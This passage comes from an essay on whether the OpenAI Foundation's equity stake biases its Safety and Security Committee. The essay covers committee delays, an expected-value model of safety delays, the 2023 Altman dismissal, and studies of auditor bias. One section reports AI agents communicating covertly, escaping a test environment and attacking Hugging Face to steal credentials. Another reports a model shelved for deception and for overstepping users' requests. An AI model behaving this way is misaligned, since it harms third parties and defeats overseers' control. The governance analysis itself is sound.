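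Altman's investments came up at the trial of a lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who accuses it of breach of charitable trust. Altman told the court that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. A U.S. House committee has asked him about OpenAI's policies for preventing conflicts of interest. Recusal can work when a director has a stake in one supplier, but it cannot solve the problem of the Foundation's endowment, because every Foundation director would have to recuse themselves.

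### Shareholders' power to remove directors

The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation then chooses the replacements.

The Foundation's stake has shrunk to about 22 percent, so it has slightly less power to protect directors from removal. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes takes about 85 percent of the remaining votes, down from 90 percent in October 2025. Microsoft's share has probably fallen to about 23 percent. If so, the other shareholders hold only about 55 percent and could not remove a director whom both the Foundation and Microsoft supported.

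Shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board, so they cannot remove anyone from the SSC. But they could punish a committee member who also sits on the company's board by voting that person off it. Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's board, so they are harder for investors to pressure than their colleagues, which is a benefit of having directors who serve only the Foundation.

### Two formal delays

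The clearest evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He told the court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn account from the person in the best position to know shows that the committee has done more than approve what the company put before it. It doesn't show whether the Foundation's shares affected the committee's judgment. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't give the dates or lengths of the delays, or the models involved. The committee existed for more than a year before the recapitalization, so both delays could have happened when the charity had much less to lose from a modest fall in the share price. It is also not known how many models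 the committee considered risky but allowed the company to release.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Not For Private Gain assembled this timeline from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts:

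- On 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating through an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.
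- OpenAI did not realize for a week that its models were responsible, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Continuing the test in June and resuming it in July were the kind of safety decisions the agreements cover. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier problems. Afterward, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September. OpenAI did not answer a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of the company's approach to safety.

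Not For Private Gain argues that the company could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and that the episode raises doubts about whether it follows the mission-only rule. The known facts fit a simpler explanation at least as well. OpenAI's staff misunderstood what they were seeing, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The incident is good evidence of weak supervision, but it does little to show that anyone put the share price first. It also exposed a limit of the SSC's best-known power, halting releases, because the models did the damage before there was a release.

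### The Astra models

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections before the release. Сизов reports that the SSC makes the final decision on such releases, so the committee presumably approved this one, or at least chose not to stop it.

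The committee may have had little written guidance. The framework's latest version, from April 2025, specified no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI promised an update and paused some of its work on Astra. Before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance. If the company had still not finished the update by 3 September, the committee had to rely on its own judgment about how much protection was enough, which is the kind of decision where a financial bias would be hardest to see.

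Later that month, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized task and the other on reporting what it had done.

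It is not clear who made the formal decision. Jain works for the company, and the news accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. The SSC could have ordered the halt, agreed to it or had no part in it. If managers withdrew the model before the committee's final review, we can learn little from the case about how the committee behaves when the company wants to go ahead with a release.

The decision counts against the view that OpenAI will release anything that might make money, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in the same month that it began asking investors for $30 billion. But an overseer who cared only about the share price could have made the same choice. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier and a Senate investigation was under way, so another incident might have cost OpenAI more than the delay did.

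In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI could reply that a charity's committee has the final say, but this would probably not satisfy him, because most of the charity's directors also run the company.

### The September 2026 update and OpenAI's answers

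Not For Private Gain checked twenty commitments in the agreements and found OpenAI compliant on five, including the preservation of the Class N rights and the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance on eight more, often because little or nothing was public. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's directors and the resources given to the Foundation. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It also objected that the Foundation still lacked a second director of its own, a gap filled when Christiano was appointed after the update.

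Not For Private Gain also criticized OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a policy published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, as a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical abilities, and it applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. The newer one has no such commitment to stop development and mostly covers models released to outsiders. The Frontier Governance Framework states that the two policies together describe the company's practices, and that OpenAI will keep using and developing the older one. This is a reasonable but partial answer to the criticism, because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, while the stricter promises in the older one do not carry the same penalty, according to Not For Private Gain.

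The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters to the SSC because Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has its own staff to oversee the company. Without staff, part-time directors have to rely largely on tests and explanations from the people whose work they are judging.

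At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argues that this is a worrying way for the chair of both boards to see the charity's role. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so he may not have been describing its oversight. If the SSC does lack staff, the Foundation can get them under paragraph 13, which requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides.

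## When would the shares and the mission call for different decisions?

Delaying an AI model can benefit both OpenAI's shareholders and the public. When it does, the OpenAI Foundation's stake does no harm and may help. The stake can mislead the Safety and Security Committee only when the two interests conflict, for example when more testing would protect the public but lower the share price. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much they differ.

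### The calculation for one delay

Suppose the committee is deciding whether to hold back a product for a few months of safety work. Four quantities matter:

- V is the value of the company.
- c is the fraction of V that the delay would cost, through lost sales or ground lost to rivals.
- p is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company.
- H is the further harm that the disaster would do to everyone else, in dollars.

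An owner who cares only about money compares the cost of the delay, c × V, with the expected loss it prevents, p × V, and delays if p is greater than c. An overseer who follows the mission also counts the harm to the public, H, so the delay prevents an expected loss of p × (V + H), and the overseer delays if p is greater than c / (1 + H/V).

Suppose a delay would cost the company 5 percent of its value, and a disaster would wipe out the company and do 99 times as much harm to the public. A financial owner would support the delay only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. Under the mission, the delay is justified if it cuts that chance by more than 0.05 points. A delay that cut the risk by 1 point would therefore be well worth it for humanity, but a shareholder would have a sound financial reason to oppose it.

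Many real decisions could fall into this gap. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15 percent. If one delay reduced that risk by a hundredth, to 14.85 percent, p would be 0.15 percentage points, which is three times what the mission requires but a small fraction of what the shareholder requires.

The gap depends heavily on H. If a disaster harmed the public only as much as the company, the thresholds would be 5 and 2.5 points, and a financially minded owner would make the right decision much more often. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 99 times V is about $50 trillion, somewhat less than half of what the world economy produces in a year. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help could cause harm on that scale, while a leak of customers' data would cause far less.

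At the same valuation, a 5 percent loss would cost the Foundation $6.5 billion, about 160 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. But the size of the stake doesn't change a purely financial owner's decision. Someone with 26 percent of the shares bears 26 percent of the cost of a delay and gets 26 percent of the benefit, so the threshold stays at 5 points.

The calculation leaves out what the public loses during a delay. Altman argues that giving people capable AI tools is itself a way to fulfill the mission, and if he is right, that loss should count too. If the public loses ten times what the company does, the mission's threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.55 points, still far below the shareholder's 5. It would pass 5 only if the public lost more than 99 times what the company did, and the mission would then favor releasing some products that shareholders would rather hold back.

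### How far the stake could move a decision

Most directors probably care about both the public and the endowment. The table below assumes a director who counts everyone's losses equally, including those of ordinary shareholders, and then adds weight to the endowment's losses. A weight of 10 means that the director counts each dollar the endowment loses as an additional $10 of harm. The delay and the disaster are the same as before.

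| Extra weight on each dollar of the endowment | Risk reduction the director requires, 2% stake | Risk reduction the director requires, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 1 | 0.051 points | 0.063 points |
| 10 | 0.06 points | 0.18 points |
| 100 | 0.15 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.88 points | 3.6 points |

A director who treats the endowment as one valuable thing among many is hardly biased at all. The stake does serious damage only if directors give far more weight to a dollar lost by the endowment than to a dollar of harm to people outside the foundation. They could do this without intending to, because the loss to the endowment is close to certain, comes within months and can be stated in dollars, while the disaster will probably not happen whichever way the committee votes. Experiments on people who are paid by those they judge give some idea of how strong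 this bias can be.

The size of the stake matters for directors like these, though not for the purely financial owner. At a weight of 100, a director whose charity owns 2 percent of the company (roughly the nonprofit's reported holding in 2023) asks for three times the risk reduction that the mission requires. A director whose charity owns 26 percent asks for more than twenty times what the mission requires.

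### The case for the stake

OpenAI expects the Foundation to be the company's largest long-term beneficiary. A long-term owner has more reason to fear a disaster than an investor who plans to sell soon after a public offering. The calculation already accounts for this by including the financial owner's possible loss of V. Such an owner would accept a 5 percent loss from a delay to avoid a 10 percent chance of ruin. But a committee that followed the mission would have ordered the same delay at a far lower risk, with or without shares.

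This safeguard also weakens if the company would survive the disaster. If the disaster would cut OpenAI's value by only a fifth, the financial owner would support the delay only if it reduced the risk by more than 25 percentage points. After the attack on Hugging Face, investors still valued OpenAI well above its spring price. The attack may have lowered the valuation, since OpenAI had hoped for an even higher one, but its effect is hard to separate from that of investors' other worries.

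Safety can also protect sales. A bank may refuse to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and a careful company may avoid lawsuits. This lowers c, the cost of a delay to shareholders. If a delay costs them nothing, the conflict disappears, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have come close to that. If a delay still costs something, both thresholds fall in proportion. At a cost of 0.5 percent, the threshold is 0.5 points of risk reduction for the shareholder and 0.005 points for the mission, so the shareholder's is still a hundred times higher.

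Taylor also defends the stake as a source of money for grants. If the grants do exceptional good, directors should give the endowment some extra weight. A charity whose dollars did ten times as much good as other people's could justify a weight of about 10, which gives a threshold of 0.18 points. A threshold anywhere near 5 points would be very hard to justify.

The Foundation also has far more money than it plans to spend soon. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which Not For Private Gain puts at less than 1 percent of its wealth. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer for Microsoft asked whether a lack of money was keeping OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers had hired, replied that OpenAI could have had more, according to Piedmont Exedra. The question was meant to defend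 the size of the stake, but if the charity already has all the money it can use, a lower share price would do its mission little harm.

Directors cannot take the endowment for themselves, so the Foundation's shares give them less reason to be greedy than a venture capitalist has on an ordinary company's board. This advantage doesn't extend to everyone whose advice may reach the committee. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, works on the safe deployment of advanced AI. He testified that he had held equity worth more than $10 million, Local News Matters reported. Achiam has shown that he cares about safety, and his colleagues once gave him a trophy for challenging Musk about it. But he has had much more to gain personally from OpenAI's growth than the Foundation's shares could give a director.

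Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, set out another defense in *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), without quite accepting it. If the committee makes OpenAI more careful than its rivals, the world may be safer with OpenAI in the lead, and OpenAI needs investors who expect a profit to stay there. In the calculation, a delay that lets a less careful company take the lead lowers p, perhaps below zero. His guest Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and coauthor of Not For Private Gain's statements, answered that OpenAI had not seemed to have much trouble attracting money or talent under its old structure. Wiblin's argument is for letting investors profit, and it would be just as strong if the Foundation owned no shares.

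### Does the warrant favor speed?

The strength of Not For Private Gain's objection to the warrant depends on when the share price must exceed ten times its starting level. If the Foundation could qualify on any day within the 15 years, a delay near the deadline might cost it the whole payment. If only the price at expiration counts, as OpenAI's description suggests, a few months' delay in 2026 would matter only if it made the company less valuable in 2040. That might happen if an early lead in AI lasts, but if rivals would have caught up within a year or two anyway, the delay would have almost no effect on the warrant.

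The warrant also magnifies losses. Suppose the share price would otherwise reach 12 times its starting level in 2040, and a delay would permanently lower it by 5 percent, to 11.4 times. The amount above the tenfold mark would shrink from 2 to 1.4, so on the gradual terms that OpenAI's description suggests, the warrant would lose 30 percent of its value, compared with 5 percent for an ordinary share. Someone who owned only the warrant would favor the delay only if it cut the risk of disaster by more than 30 percentage points.

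The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which weaken this effect. If the warrant covers two-fifths as many shares as the Foundation owns, the two holdings together lose 6.6 percent. The warrant would then raise the financial owner's threshold from 5 to 6.6 points, while the mission's stays at 0.05. Not For Private Gain is right about the direction of the incentive, at least if delays have lasting costs. But the ordinary shares account for most of the gap between the two thresholds, and directors who will probably have left the board by 2040 may not think much about a payment due then.

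### When a charity's plans depend on the share price

The share price can influence a charity even if no director thinks about it during a vote. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. It has put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, in charge of grants for AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen in charge of life sciences. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor traces the money for this work to the recapitalization.

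Each new program adds people who would suffer if the endowment shrank, such as researchers waiting for the second year of a grant. They have good reasons to want the share price not to fall, and directors will hear from them. The Foundation has no known oversight staff, so its employees may tell directors more about uses for the money than about the harm a model could do.

So far this dependence is weak, because the Foundation could keep up its planned spending after losing most of its wealth. Not For Private Gain wants it to give faster and points out that a private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent a year. The Foundation would spend about $14 billion a year at that rate and OpenAI's latest valuation, and a 5 percent fall in the share price would cut grants by roughly $700 million a year. Faster giving would do more good now, but it would also make a costly halt more painful unless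 the Foundation first diversified some of its wealth.

The Foundation's ties to the company could also affect which grants it makes. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might avoid paying for research that could uncover dangers in its own models, and might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. The group did not identify a grant that fit either description. It has since questioned the Foundation's role as a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing company money to the nonprofit, so the Foundation may be paying for something OpenAI Group would otherwise have funded.

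### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board has publicly overruled the company's leadership once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. At the time, the nonprofit had complete legal control of the business and a reported stake of only about 2 percent, plus the right to profits above the caps.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. By 18 November, investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. The next day the board instead named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated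 both men and resigned. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November.

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats. Their replacements included Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, both reputed to be friendlier to investors, according to Fortune (2023). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

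Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported. A law firm's review also attributed it to a loss of trust, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The episode is still often seen as a win for profit over safety.

The two issues are hard to separate completely, because a board cannot judge whether a product is safe if it cannot believe its chief executive. Tasha McCauley, another of the departed directors, testified that the board had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling it. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk plans to appeal.

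The board was not voting on a release, so the dismissal is weak evidence about the thresholds above. It is better evidence on whether a charity's board can carry through a decision that the company's employees and investors oppose. The nonprofit's own stake did not stop the directors from acting, though they may not have expected the dismissal to put its value at risk. At the $80 billion valuation OpenAI reached in a share sale three months later, a 2 percent stake would have been worth $1.6 billion.

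The stake also doesn't explain why the board gave way. Fortune attributes this to the threat of a mass departure, which Microsoft made credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI employees' pay. The board weakened its position further by refusing to explain itself. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

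### Employees' and investors' equity

A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, attributes the board's defeat to equity held by other people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a company refuses to adopt a profitable but harmful practice, a bidder who would adopt it can offer shareholders more than their shares are worth now. Many shareholders may dislike the practice, but each has too few votes to affect the outcome and feels little responsibility for it, so they sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the practice themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales call this gradual loss of a company's social commitments "amoral drift".

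One proposed remedy is a board like a charitable foundation's, which shareholders cannot easily replace. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, but the board still lost. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI had protected itself against the wrong people. It had given employees and Microsoft a share in its future profits because it had little else to pay them with. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary shareholders, they could halt the company, employees by leaving and Microsoft by withdrawing its computers.

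Employees had a lot of money at risk. The share sale that closed in February 2024 let them sell to outside investors at nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion valuation. After the dismissal, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero.

The chapter openly speculates about motives, though, and money is not the only plausible one. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that would not explain itself. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, also signed the employees' letter. He had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so a sudden concern for his shares doesn't seem to fully explain why he signed. Knowing whether employees with more equity were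 more likely to sign would help, but about 96 percent of the staff signed, which leaves few non-signers for comparison.

The power of employees and Microsoft therefore mattered much more in 2023 than the nonprofit's own stake. Their equity was probably a large part of why they used that power, though this is unproven.

If the Safety and Security Committee halted an important model today, employees would again expect their shares to fall, regardless of how much the Foundation owned. Many of them now have more to lose, because OpenAI's valuation is more than fifteen times what it was in the 2024 sale. The directors of 2023 were willing to act but could not sustain their decision. The Foundation's larger stake also creates a different danger, because directors who worry about the endowment may never act.

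A short delay is much less provocative than dismissing a popular chief executive, and Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Whitmer nevertheless doubts whether its members would stand firm over a product worth billions. When he spoke in November 2025, the committee had four part-time directors, including Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

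The Harvard chapter discusses changing employees' incentives by tying the number of shares they receive to whether the company meets safety goals. Someone would have to judge whether it had met them, and a board that had already drifted from its mission would be a poor choice. Such awards usually cover three years, and some of the harms that matter most might not appear until long after that.

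## Do people judge differently when they are paid by those they judge?

Inspectors whose income depends on the company they inspect report far fewer problems than they should, at least when the company can hire someone else. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

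### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. Factories paid about $480 for an audit. Researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

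The researchers put a random half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this to about 5 percent. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 7 percent of readings as over the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

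The factories under the new rules also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the estimate comes from a few very high readings at factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

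Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' power to choose and pay their auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the repeat measurements. If the Foundation sold its shares but nobody checked its safety decisions, it would copy only part of this reform.

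### Bias in people who are trying to be fair

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. At the Foundation, a more likely problem is a director who sincerely underestimates a danger. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

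Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor.

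The difference is modest, but the study involved no real money or client. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The other two experiments are more relevant to the Foundation, because some of the participants had nothing to gain from a biased answer. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each of them. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Each agent then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value, earning an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

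The sellers' agents gave an average private valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences in pay had no clear effect on the private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee, who could only lose money by being biased, gave valuations that favored their client. But with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

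The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Giving agents and clients a few minutes to get to know each other made no clear difference, but directors may work with OpenAI's managers for years.

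These results suggest that taking someone's side can bias people's judgment even when they gain nothing from it. Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the mission-only rule requires them to set that role aside when they judge safety. The agents could not set their role aside even for a company they had only just read about. If directors can't either, selling the Foundation's shares would leave much of the bias in place, because the nine would still be on both boards.

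Moore and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the agents wanted to stay consistent with the price they had already given their clients. Directors who have told investors that OpenAI's products are safe could feel the same pressure. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who serve only on the Foundation's board, have less reason to feel it.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

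The Foundation's stake is public knowledge. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make it more harmful, though people often expect the opposite. In its experiment, students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* reports that there were 146 participants.

According to the method quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, after reading a value suggested by an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high. In some cases, a note under the advice disclosed this incentive to the estimator.

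Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) recount in *The Limits of Transparency* that advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers therefore earned more than when the conflict stayed secret, and estimators earned less. Loewenstein and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

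Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of people followed the advice if the adviser had not disclosed this interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser had. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and were uncomfortable about seeming to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or take time to think.

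Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up fairly well. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore followed up the coin experiment with one on house prices in Pittsburgh, and estimators again did worse when advisers disclosed the conflict. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one repeat of that work, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. Sah found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice.

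Other experiments have found that disclosure does some good. Cain and Banker review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Disclosure seems to do less harm, or even to help, when people get feedback on the advice, can punish bad advisers or share strong professional norms. Cain and Banker object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is not neutral, but the objection is reasonable. Safety committees also get little feedback, because nobody tells them afterward what the correct answer was, except perhaps when a model causes a disaster.

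The estimators in these experiments resemble the members of the Safety and Security Committee, and the advisers resemble OpenAI's staff. The staff have examined the model closely, and many of them own equity in the company. Committee members know this but may not know how much to discount a reassuring test report. A second opinion from someone without equity could help. In the 2011 experiments, people gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time, but only if they knew which was which and the biased advice was clearly biased.

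### Bond ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and rating agencies grade how likely the borrower is to repay it. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

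Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. Changes in the economy that affected both agencies' ratings can't explain this, because the comparison uses Moody's as the benchmark. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as expected if financial incentives biased the ratings.

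Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies can be expected to share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's ratings may have risen because it learned good news that investors did not have. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because the issuers with the most to gain from a better rating also had the most reason to share good news.

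Evidence from more recent ratings also points to bias. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The Foundation could make a version of Bonsall's argument, because an overseer close to OpenAI may learn things that an outsider would not. But this access doesn't depend on the Foundation's shares in OpenAI.

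### How much of this applies to the Foundation?

The Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies wanted to keep the clients who paid them. The Foundation's directors have no client to lose, because the Foundation keeps its shares however they vote, and they cannot spend the endowment on themselves. The shares therefore probably influence the directors less than the auditing and rating studies would suggest. Altman and D'Angelo are closer to the auditors' position in one respect, because they have a personal financial interest through their equity in Cerebras, an OpenAI business partner.

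The agents on a fixed fee are a better comparison, because any benefit from their bias went to someone else. But they were helping a client negotiate, while the Foundation's directors look after money meant for the public. An experiment in which the money went to a charity the judge cared about would be an even closer comparison.

As a rough estimate from the agents' errors, a similar bias at OpenAI would change few decisions. Buyers' agents undervalued the company by 20 to 30 percent in the two experiments. In the earlier example of a delayed product, the mission's threshold was a risk reduction of 0.05 percentage points. If committee members underestimated the benefit of a delay by the same proportion as the agents, they would order it only if it actually cut the risk by at least 0.06 to 0.07 points.

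The bias could be much larger in practice, because the risk from a new AI model is harder to estimate than the value of a company. The agents all had the same information about the company, which limited how far a sincere valuation could stray. Two well-informed people's estimates of the chance that a model will cause a disaster can easily differ by a factor of ten. If directors leaned toward the lower estimate because a halt would be expensive, they could require a risk reduction of 0.5 points, ten times what the mission requires, and still believe they were being fair.

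Officials who regulate a company that their own government owns are a closer comparison in one way, because the profits go to the government and not to the officials personally.

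## What happens when a government owns the firms it regulates?

A government that owns part of a company has much the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation. It gains when the company prospers, and it also writes or enforces the safety rules that may hold the company back.

Governments should find it easier than the Foundation to resist the bias that ownership can create. They get most of their money from taxes on the whole economy, while the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in one company. Voters can remove a government that neglects their safety, and people whom an agency fails to protect can often sue it. Nobody elects the Foundation's directors, and only the attorneys general have a clear power to take them to court. If governments are lenient with their own companies despite these advantages, the Foundation has more reason to worry about its own bias.

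### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

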